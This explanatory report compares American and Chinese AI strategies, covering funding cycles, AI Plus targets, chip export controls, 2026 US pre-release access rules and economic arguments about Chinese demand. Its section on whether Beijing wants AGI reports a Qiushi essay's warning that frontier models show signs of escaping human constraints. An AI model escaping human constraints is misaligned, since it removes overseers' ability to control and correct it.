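# American and Chinese AI strategies, and whether China's economy can sustain frontier progress

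## What it takes to stay at the frontier, and why China's economy is in question

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build models that follow some months behind and usually cost much less to use. Private investment drives most of the American effort, while government planning plays a larger role in China. Chinese developers also have less capital, fewer advanced chips and a smaller home market. The best models have become steadily more expensive to build, and analysts disagree about whether China's economy can keep paying for them.

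A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, checking a contract and explaining a medical result. Stronger models have overtaken those that were at the frontier two years ago, so a country stays at the frontier only by building new models about as fast as the leaders do.

Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and changing those numbers until the outputs improve. Running the trained model each time somebody uses it is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

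Each generation of models costs more mainly because extra compute has diminishing returns. Each further improvement of the same size has tended to take a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Besides the final training run, developers also pay for the compute researchers use on experiments, many of which fail. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, based on the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, that the company was spending several times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving its existing customers.

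Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive, but any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, so following is a different economic task from leading. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) announced a steep price cut on one of the company's cheaper models. It also said another of its models had helped engineers rewrite the software that serves customers, which lowered running costs.

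An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying its maker for each use. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026), R. David Edelman of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how open open-weight models are, because their makers often keep the training data to themselves, as Edelman also pointed out. This report also uses the term diffusion, which means the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and households. A country can be good at diffusion and mediocre at building models, or the reverse.

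### The funding cycle

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes how developers pay to stay at the frontier. Researchers use compute to build a stronger model, which makes for better products. More people and firms adopt those products, and the revenue pays for a larger round of compute. Investors fund the start of the cycle because developers must pay for chips and researchers' salaries before the new model earns anything.

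Friar's evidence is that OpenAI's compute and revenue grew at about the same rate from 2023 to 2025. That fits the cycle but does not show which caused which, since a company with more customers would rent more chips anyway. Friar was also speaking for a business that needs investors to believe in the pattern. For a comparison with China, Friar's more useful claim is that OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster with more compute, which would mean that supply was limiting the company. Some critics of China's position think demand is a tighter limit than supply there.

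The cycle is fragile because developers must reserve data centres and chips years ahead, while customers can change their minds in a week. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its promised spending even if its customers use little, and that many of those customers may cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors. It has been trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. A developer therefore needs both a good market today and suppliers and backers who expect a much bigger one. If that expectation is weak, the developer may never get the compute, however good its researchers are.

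### Where the cycle can break, and what can fill the gap

In the long run, private demand has to sustain the cycle. *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026) quotes the angel investor Jun Xu, who argues that the revenue available to AI companies tracks the cost of white-collar labour. Suppose an AI system saves an accountant one hour. That hour is worth about $60 to an employer in a richer country who pays accountants $60 an hour, and about $15 to an employer in a poorer country who pays $15. The second employer would therefore pay the developer at most a quarter of what the first might, although the chips cost no less in the poorer country. Knowledge work is paid work done mainly by handling information, such as programming, law or administration. A country's knowledge-work pay bill, the total pay of everyone who does such work, is a rough ceiling on what AI that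 does their tasks could earn there.

This ceiling is only rough, because cheap AI may do jobs that nobody paid for before, and developers can sell abroad, as many Chinese start-ups plan to do from the start. But revenue can also fall well short of it. Ngai and Leung describe Chinese firms that prefer building software to buying it, and large state-owned enterprises that value a large headcount and resist automation. Open weights can also reduce revenue, because a firm that downloads a model may never pay its maker.

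Outside capital covers the difference between what developers spend and what customers pay. Shareholders, lenders and cloud companies can fund a developer through years of losses, and the United States has far more of this money. American capital markets give companies such as OpenAI high valuations despite limited revenue, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by Richard Gray and Michael Gary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Edelman thought it highly likely that the spare cash of a few American technology giants exceeds what the Chinese Communist Party can marshal for AI, though he offered this as an impression for others to check. If investors stopped expecting large profits from AI, they could withdraw their money as quickly as they supplied it, and the American cycle would break at outside funding,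 which now looks like its strongest part. In China, subsidies often go to whole industries. Many firms enter to compete for them and profits shrink, which gives private investors less reason to join.

The state can intervene at nearly any point in the cycle. Chinese authorities already give data centres cheap electricity and discounted land, and a government can also invest in chip factories or buy AI services for its own offices. But it cannot buy chips that nobody will sell, and American export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China, restrict how much compute Chinese developers can buy. Kyle Chan, the other Brookings researcher, told Hass that the controls slow Chinese developers now but also push China to build its own chip industry, so their effect may weaken with time. Governments can also harm their own developers with a subsidy that sets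 off a price war or a rule that stops employers from replacing staff with software, since both leave less revenue for the next model.

### Three meanings of sustaining frontier progress

"Sustaining frontier progress" could mean any of three outcomes, and China could achieve one but not another.

The most demanding way to stay at the frontier is to lead it, by building the best general-purpose models in the world or sharing that position. To do this, China would need its funding cycle to run as fast as the American one, and probably faster for a while, since it starts from behind. Neither Chan nor Edelman expects that to happen. Chan saw "no way" for Chinese developers to match American spending on research, compute and experiments in what he called the virtual world. He expected China to innovate faster in physical AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, which is also technical leadership,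 though not in frontier models.

A second possibility is following at a steady distance, with Chinese models matching the American ones of some months earlier. If the cost of building a frontier model multiplies by *g* each year, and better methods divide the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability by *e* each year, then a follower who stays *L* years behind pays the leader's current bill divided by (*g* × *e*)^*L*. For example, if frontier costs tripled every year and the cost of a fixed level halved, a follower one year behind would pay a sixth of what the leader pays. The follower would still need a funding cycle, because its bill would triple every year along with the leader's. An economy that can afford this year's bill may not be able to afford the bill three years later. The follower's position improves if it can copy cheaply, for instance by distillation, which means training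 one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and worsens if the leaders' research starts to speed itself up.

China might also gain economically from AI without being near the frontier. The CSIS analysis says that by embedding AI in its leading industries, China could extract substantial productivity gains "even if its frontier models and hardware lag". Much of Chinese policy takes this approach, including the government's AI Plus programme to spread AI use across the economy. Chan called this attitude "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can, and several American developers have declared it their goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because Beijing wants them to and partly because of constraints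 on the industry.

Low prices deprive a developer that is trying to lead of revenue, but they help the factory or hospital that uses its models. A developer still has to build the next good-enough model, and the gains from using such models would be smaller if the most valuable work turned out to need the best ones. Gray and Gary were also not convinced that China is ahead in diffusion, because the surveys they compared contradict one another.

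### "State-led" and "labour-based"

When critics call China's economy state-led, they mean that officials, more than consumers or private investors, decide where much of the money goes. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials concentrate on wide domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) goes further and argues that China's economic governance and a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation prevent it from leading an AI industrial revolution. In such a cycle, factories make more than customers will buy, prices and profits fall, and firms hold back on wages and hiring, which weakens demand again and would leave few firms eager to pay for expensive software.

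The label fits the system better than it fits the companies, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are private businesses. Competition for industrial subsidies is mostly local, so "the state" is often several city and provincial governments backing rival firms.

The other half of the critics' case is that China's economy is "labour-based", meaning that it has low wages, a very large industrial and manual workforce, and comparatively little well-paid office work. Much of such an economy is in labour-intensive sectors, such as farming, construction, delivery and garment-making, where labour is a large part of the cost and little of the work is done at a computer, so companies selling language models have a smaller market there.

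This second label is disputed. According to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, the country has too many young knowledge workers and too few factory workers because of a push for mass college enrolment that began in 1999. The same essay attributes China's service sector being smaller than those of similarly sized economies to low household spending. If that is right, China has plenty of people able to do knowledge work but too few employers ready to pay well for it. Jun Xu's argument still holds, because it depends on workers' pay rather than their education. The outlook changes somewhat, though, because a skills shortage would take a generation to fix, whereas higher household spending could enlarge the market for office work sooner if Beijing chose to bring it about.

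### Who disagrees, and about what

There are no two tidy camps. Guo and Xu think the structure of China's economy rules out leadership. Ngai and Leung accept that the home market yields less profit, but expect Chinese companies to get by on efficiency, open weights and foreign customers. Chan and Edelman expect the United States to stay in front on general-purpose models and are much less sure that it will put them to use faster. Their differences, and those of other analysts, come down to six matters:

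- Knowledge work: whether China's office work is too small and too badly paid to support frontier developers, as Jun Xu's argument implies, or whether a large educated workforce and new uses of AI will enlarge the market.
- Revenue and finance: whether foreign sales, investors and the state can make up for thin profits at home.
- Chips and electricity: Jun Xu says that China's problem is demand and not chips. Chan says that the chip controls do bind, and Edelman adds that China has the advantage in electricity.
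- Adoption: whether China is really spreading AI through its economy faster than the United States, and whether output rises as a result.
- Jobs and political control: Farquharson (2026), in *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, reports that China's cabinet, the State Council, told local governments in October 2026 to be prudent about deploying AI in labour-intensive industries, though policy still strongly favours diffusion. A commentary in The Korea Times (2026) argues that a welfare state may be an essential complement to new technology, because it absorbs the shock to workers. A further question is how much independence the state will allow the companies that build the models.
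- Model quality: how far Chinese models trail, and whether a follower with less compute can hold that distance as the leaders' spending grows.

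## How the American and Chinese strategies work

The American federal government mostly lets companies decide what AI to build. It helps them by easing rules and promoting their exports, and it tries to keep the most advanced chips out of China. The Chinese government publishes national goals for where AI should be used and by when, and expects ministries, local governments, state-owned firms and private companies to pursue them. The table gives the main differences as of December 2026.

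| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stay ahead in the most capable models and have other countries build on American technology | Spread AI through the whole economy and become self-reliant in chips and software |
| Money | Mostly company profits, shareholders and lenders | Companies' own money, plus state-backed funds, local subsidies and state-owned firms |
| Instruments | Lighter rules, faster permits, export promotion, chip controls | National plans, local targets, vouchers, pilot projects, government purchases |
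| Openness | Strongest models closed, though the government encourages open ones | Many leading models open-weight, with official support |
| Checks before release | Government access, voluntary on paper, aimed at hacking ability | Compulsory registration, aimed largely at political content |

### China's plans since 2017

China's first national AI strategy, the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains that the officials behind the plan were thinking of facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not foresee general-purpose models. They also created few new funding mechanisms. Government venture funds had existed since 2005, and the plan steered them towards AI, including in inland regions where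 private investors were scarce.

Between 2020 and 2022 the Communist Party cracked down on China's technology companies. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and then for deepfakes. Many provisions, such as a duty to transmit "positive energy", were too vague to enforce, but the rules also created a compulsory register of algorithms, which the regulator later adapted for chatbots.

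OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind in AI, at a time when its economy was slowing sharply. In April 2023, China's regulator published draft rules for generative AI that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was much softer. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, was the second body to sign it. Signing order reflects rank in Chinese government, so the NDRC's position was a sign that the government was giving growth more weight relative to control.

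Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in this history, in which Chinese leaders loosen the rules when they feel technologically weak and tighten them when they feel strong. A few policy shifts are thin evidence for such a pattern, and Singer and Sheehan themselves say it became harder to apply in 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence while the economy stayed weak. Beijing has since mixed the two approaches. It required labels on AI-generated content and watched DeepSeek more closely, but it also pushed much harder for companies and public services to use AI.

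That push is called AI Plus. Premier Li Qiang introduced it in the government work report of March 2024, and the State Council set out the details in August 2025 in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The council named six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

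The council's list of smart devices for these targets includes AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearables, so a family that replaces its old phones may help meet the target without any factory changing how it works. People often misread the targets, as VandeHei does when he describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy. The council also did not specify what the percentages are a share of or how officials should measure them, so the targets are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a test of whether the policy has worked.

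In March 2026, China's national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030 and puts AI Plus into the country's main economic blueprint. By VandeHei's count, the plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures", which drew attention abroad, with AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, has narrower wording. In it, the government promises "unconventional measures" for a list of priorities that includes integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials. AI models are not on that list but appear a section later, among several frontier technologies in which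 the government wants breakthroughs.

China's planners treat compute as public infrastructure. They want to monitor and schedule computing power nationally, have the government buy computing services, and study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" clusters of AI chips. They also describe demand in the economy as "sluggish" and the mismatch between strong supply and weak demand as "acute". Critics who doubt that China's home market can pay for frontier models base their argument on much the same diagnosis.

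### How a plan in Beijing reaches a company

A Chinese five-year plan binds officials. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, explains that a new planning law requires every local government to make its own arrangements for carrying out the plan. Central funds must go first to the plan's major projects. Companies also pay attention to the plan because the industries it favours are due to receive preferential finance and policy support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

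The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI Plus and told each region to adapt the policy to local conditions. Ministries write versions for their own sectors. The manufacturing version, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The planning and energy agencies have issued a similar document for energy.

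Provinces then set targets that fit their industries. Liaoning's target, in the north-eastern industrial belt, is an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027, combining Shenyang's heavy industry with Dalian's technology firms. Singer and Sheehan, writing a month before the State Council's directive, called AI Plus "more like a policy meme" than a specific policy, meaning that it told officials across the system what Beijing wanted and made it easier for them to find money for it. Local leaders also have their own reasons to join in, since an active AI programme attracts investment and makes them look competent to their superiors.

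Small companies get much of their help from local governments. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen issue compute vouchers, which start-ups can spend on data-centre time to train or run models. A voucher is typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered to cover up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The NDRC encouraged such vouchers in guidance it wrote after a meeting in December 2023. Many local governments have since added model vouchers, which help firms pay to use other developers' models. These vouchers cover only models registered with the internet regulator, so the subsidy also rewards developers for complying with the content rules.

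Larger sums come through guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that steer capital to industries the government favours. Cities and provinces have run such funds for years, and there is now a national one for venture capital. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that the national fund was worth $138 billion and that robotics and other "embodied" AI were a key target, so only part of the money could reach developers of language models. The State Council also plans national pilot bases, where companies can develop and try out AI applications on shared platforms. The state is also a customer, and in 2025 state-owned enterprises and local governments hurried to install DeepSeek's models despite billions of dollars in debt.

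China built up its steel, solar, battery and electric-vehicle industries in much the same way, with each local government backing its own favoured firms. The method is good at getting thousands of firms to try something, but less suited to training a frontier model, which requires one developer to have an enormous number of good chips in one place. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's article, the vouchers can pay for a small specialised model or part of a start-up's running costs, but not for a large general-purpose model.

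The laboratories behind China's best models are therefore somewhat outside this system. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, and China's leaders seem to have been as surprised as anyone by its success. Alibaba funds its models from its large commercial business. The five-year plan promises companies more say in national research programmes, and more freedom over technical methods when they lead a state project. Jernite and colleagues also write that state funds have anchored investment rounds in model developers, though the draft does not yet cite a source. Official attention also brings constraints. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial authorities screened DeepSeek's prospective investors and that some of its staff had handed in their passports.

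### Private money and public help in the United States

No American document resembles the five-year plan, partly because the federal government does not control most of the money. Jernite and colleagues calculate that in June 2026 the ten most valuable companies on American stock markets, all technology firms with major stakes in AI, made up 34% of the value of all listed American shares. The big cloud companies among them also invest in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often with computing credits instead of cash. By a similar but rough measure that includes more AI companies, among them the leading private developers, AI-related firms make up about 38% of the American market and 23% of the Chinese one.

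The main statement of American strategy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which has three parts. The first aims to speed up innovation, chiefly by removing rules. The second aims to get data centres, chip factories and power plants built faster, chiefly by making permits easier to obtain. The third, on diplomacy and security, aims to sell American AI to friendly countries while denying key technology to rivals. *America's AI Action Plan* also favours open-weight models. It argues, as Chan does, that the shortage of strong American ones leaves Chinese developers an important route to foreign users. Chan suggests that the government pay American laboratories to release some.

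In the same month President Trump ordered the creation of an AI exports programme. Groups of American companies assemble full packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and the government helps sell them abroad. A foreign ministry or bank that builds its systems on such a package is likely to stay a customer, which brings in revenue for the next generation of models and keeps Chinese suppliers out. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft. They worry that it will merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway, in which case it would change little about who builds on American AI.

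Export controls on chips are the other half of this foreign policy. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and kept the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to the whole country in October 2022 and again in 2023. According to Chan, the controls are meant to keep American technology from strengthening China's military and to preserve the American lead in frontier models. Fairly narrow rules about who can buy could in principle serve the military purpose, but preserving the lead in models also requires limiting what ordinary Chinese companies can buy, so the controls directly affect Alibaba and DeepSeek.

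### The 2026 turn to government access before release

The Trump administration came into office promising to leave AI companies alone, but in 2026 it began to intervene in what they released. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that the president signed on June 2, requires security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

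The order also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The period ends when those partners get the model, so the general public may have to wait longer, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some officials had wanted a compulsory system. Its source credits the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks with keeping the system voluntary and shortening the window.

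Two events in June cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government relied on verbal evidence and reported no evaluation by experts. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that the company called this the best way to work with the administration but did not want such vetting to become permanent.

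The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but has not published it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. The Center is on the left and usually wants more regulation of technology companies than Cato does, but Cato reaches nearly the same verdict, calling the framework "a licensing system in disguise". The administration can fairly reply that no law requires a developer to take part, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate.

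A month of government access hurts the funding cycle because it uses up part of the period when a frontier model earns most, while nobody else has one as good. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that the new limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The limits also complicate the exports programme. Conner points out that because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. An ally would want to know both before deciding whether to build its public services on American AI.

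### Where "America builds, China applies" is too neat

VandeHei describes America as obsessed with building superior AI and China as obsessed with control and adoption. A good deal of this is true. Washington has no adoption targets like those in AI Plus, and nothing in China matches American private spending on frontier models. But the description leaves out too much of what each country does.

China develops AI as well as applying it. Jernite and colleagues count 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States that have published an original open-weight model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. The count excludes closed models, where American developers are strongest, but China would hardly need 15 separate developers of large models if it were interested only in applying AI. Chan calls the Chinese approach "full-stack", from chips to applications, and likens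 the push for a domestic chip industry to the Manhattan Project.

The United States is applying AI as well as building it. Much of the June order is about getting agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities to use AI to defend their computers. Most American adoption happens without any plan, as companies buy software they think will pay for itself. Observers disagree even about the physical industries where China is supposed to be ahead. VandeHei thinks China is far in front on self-driving cars, while Chan says the industry widely regards Google's Waymo and Tesla as the leaders.

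The contrast in regulation has also faded. Until 2026, American policy relied mostly on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after something had gone wrong, while Chinese developers had to register public chatbots with the state. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the Chinese regulator in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Now both governments examine important models before release. Chinese regulators test whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, and American agencies test whether a model can break into computers. China has published rules for its system, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the American approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

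Openness also divides the two strategies less than it once did. Chinese policy strongly favours open-source AI, and the State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to it. But in October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in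 advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

As drafted, the controls do not restrict free downloads or online access, the two main ways Chinese laboratories reach foreign users. They would have more effect on a company that wanted to install a closed model in a customer's data centre abroad, a common way to serve banks and governments that will not send their data to China. If Chinese developers start keeping their best models closed to earn more from them, the controls would affect more of their business.

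### Whether Beijing wants artificial general intelligence

The idea that China applies what others build depends partly on a claim about its motives. Chan, who coined the phrase "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" for China's attitude, told the House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Most of the official documents fit this reading. The AI Plus directive covers areas from crop breeding to childcare, and its measurable targets are for AI use.

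Chan acknowledged that some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk openly about trying to achieve AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told interviewers that AGI is the company's goal. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented AGI as a stage on the way to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These companies' goals are not state policy, but they train most of the models that the policy depends on.

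The Five-Year Plan is also hard to reconcile with Chan's claim that AGI is not among Beijing's goals. Its chapter on compute and algorithms commits the government to encouraging work on agents and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The reference to general AI is only half a sentence in a very long document, with no budget or date attached, and Chinese officials sometimes use the same term for both AGI and general-purpose models of the kind that already exist.

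In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is good evidence that people near the top of the party take very powerful AI seriously, but weaker evidence that they want to build it, because a government with that fear might just as well try to slow everyone down.

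Official silence on AGI proves little. The American order of June 2026 does not mention AGI or superintelligence either, and few people would conclude that American developers are uninterested. Spending is probably a better guide. The Chinese state's AI spending looks scattered across many provinces and industries, through small vouchers and broad funds. That is a sensible way to spread AI but makes very little sense for a race to AGI. The large, concentrated effort is in chips, which would help with either aim, so Beijing may be keeping open the option of pursuing AGI.

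If China's leaders decided that AGI was essential to national power, they could fund a huge training effort without waiting for customers, and the weak home market would matter much less. They would still need chips, and would have to take many of them from the companies that now build China's best models. There is no public sign of such a programme so far, so Chinese laboratories have to raise most of the money for frontier models from customers, investors and their parent companies.

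## The case that China's economic structure will hold it back

Sceptics argue that China's economy cannot supply the money its AI laboratories need to lead, and that the state cannot make up the difference. Their case, at its strongest, runs as follows:

1. Frontier models are so expensive that, over time, customers have to pay for them.
2. What customers will pay tracks the cost of white-collar labour, which is far smaller in China.
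3. Chinese companies are unwilling to pay for software, and large state-owned ones prize headcount and resist automation.
4. Expensive labour creates demand for automation, while weak household income, overcapacity and deflation suppress it in China.
5. A party-state can produce isolated breakthroughs, but an industrial revolution needs a long chain of them.
6. Therefore China cannot lead in AI.

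Few people accept every part of this argument. The second premise comes from Jun Xu, and the third comes from Ngai and Leung, who do not accept the conclusion. The fourth and fifth come from Di Guo and Chenggang Xu of Stanford University's Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

### What cheap office work does to the market

Jun Xu told Ngai and Leung that Chinese demand for AI is "cheaper and smaller". Low salaries are one reason, and the kind of work people do is another. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a larger share of China's workforce does physical work than in developed economies, so current AI threatens a smaller share of its jobs.

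Low wages in China may hurt AI developers more than the wage gap implies. Mei, on the website of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, estimates that AI systems can often work at less than 10–15% of the cost of human labour. Suppose a developer spends $6 on computing to do an hour of an accountant's work. If the accountant earns $60 an hour, the developer and the employer have $54 of savings to share. If the accountant earns $15, they have only $9, so a wage a quarter as high leaves a gain only a sixth as large. This extra loss shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Chinese developers also pay their own staff less, with AI engineers earning about $57,000 a year by Ngai and Leung's figures, but this does not reduce the cost of chips.

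Ngai and Leung put China's software market at roughly a quarter of the American one, which they value at $237 billion. China's economy is more than half the size of America's at market exchange rates, so economic size cannot explain the whole gap. They attribute part of the gap to the habit of building tools in-house. That habit probably hurts sellers of finished software more than sellers of models, since a firm that writes its own programs may want a good coding model.

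The start-up 01.AI shows how these pressures affect a developer. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded it in 2023 to build language models, and it soon moved into AI agents for tasks such as procurement and insurance broking. One of its customers is a mining company in Perth, Australia, where office workers earn far more than they do in China.

Jun Xu's further claim, that China's problem is demand and not chips, is harder to accept. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) describes Chinese companies struggling to decide whether to raise or cut prices as demand grows for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Lower prices would win customers, while higher prices would protect margins and ration scarce computing power. Companies would not need to ration computing power if they had idle chips. In KrASIA's *Qiming’s Alex Zhou on staying half a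 step ahead*, Zhou, an investor, cites an official figure that Chinese token use rose 1,800-fold in two years, far faster than computing capacity. That growth started from very little, and heavy use at very low prices can still bring in little money. Jun Xu may therefore be right that revenue is a problem but wrong to rule out a chip shortage.

### Does expensive labour produce better machines?

Guo and Xu make a broader claim than Jun Xu. They argue that high American labour costs create demand for automation in every sector, including research. High wages alone cannot be enough to produce a frontier AI developer, since Switzerland has higher income per person than the United States but no such developer. But the idea that expensive labour encourages labour-saving technology has a long history in economics.

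John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes relatively expensive, people have a reason to invent ways of using less of it. In 1962 H. J. Habakkuk used this idea to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers, who were short of workers, mechanised faster than British ones. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, recounts this history and adds a Chinese example from Mark Elvin. Chinese workers in the fourteenth century spun hemp on a sophisticated wheel, but they later abandoned it and never used it for cotton. Elvin argued that labour was too cheap for the wheel to be profitable.

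The best-known modern version is Robert Allen's account of the British Industrial Revolution. In *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen, 2018), he uses the spinning jenny, the first machine to spin cotton commercially. A jenny was worth buying only if

labour saved × wage > cost of the machine.

The same machine could therefore be profitable in a country with high wages and lose money in one with low wages. Allen calculates that the spinning jenny was profitable in England but not in France. His earlier paper, *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2013), estimates that London labourers in the first half of the eighteenth century earned about three times as much as labourers in northern Italy. Guo and Xu make a similar argument about AI, with an AI subscription in place of the jenny and an accountant in place of the spinner.

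Historians still dispute Allen's account. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider gathered thousands of records of English hand spinners and found that most earned very little, which would remove the motive for replacing them with machines. Allen replies that the records do not show how many hours the spinners worked, and that many come from charity schemes and spinning schools, whose workers were unusually slow. Humphries and Schneider answer that nobody knows how many spinners matched the "sturdy", hardworking one in Allen's calculations.

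Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) challenge the thesis more directly in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. They compared 41 English counties and found that textile manufacturing grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful. Those two factors, together with access to markets, explained about 70% of the variation in textile employment. If a county's wages were 1% higher in the 1760s, the share of its men working in textiles in 1831 tended to be about 6% lower. In their view, skilled artisans who could build and repair complicated machines mattered most.

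Their result does not quite refute Allen, because a factory in low-wage Lancashire could sell its yarn anywhere in England. Wages where a firm produces and wages where its customers live can have opposite effects. A Chinese laboratory might likewise benefit from cheap engineers at home and well-paid office workers abroad, if it could reach those customers.

Other critics doubt that high English wages made labour expensive for employers. *The Last Crusade* recounts an argument by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda that English workers earned more than French ones because they produced more, which kept the labour cost of each item low. It also gives Joel Mokyr's view that wages may influence what people invent but not how fast they invent. Pseudoerasmus' *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution* (2016) points out that Italians had mechanised part of silk production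 before 1700 without a high-wage economy.

According to Acemoglu, the high-wage thesis holds when better technology reduces the extra output from one more worker. If output *Y* depends on labour *L* and technology *θ*, that extra output is ∂*Y*/∂*L*, and scarce labour encourages innovation when ∂²*Y*/∂*L*∂*θ* is negative. If better technology instead increases the extra output, scarce labour discourages innovation, partly because fewer people are there to use the new tools. An AI system that does a clerk's whole job may belong to the first case, and one that helps an engineer design more parts may belong to the second. A large, cheap, educated workforce attracts developers in the second case, so Guo and Xu's argument works best if AI mostly replaces people.

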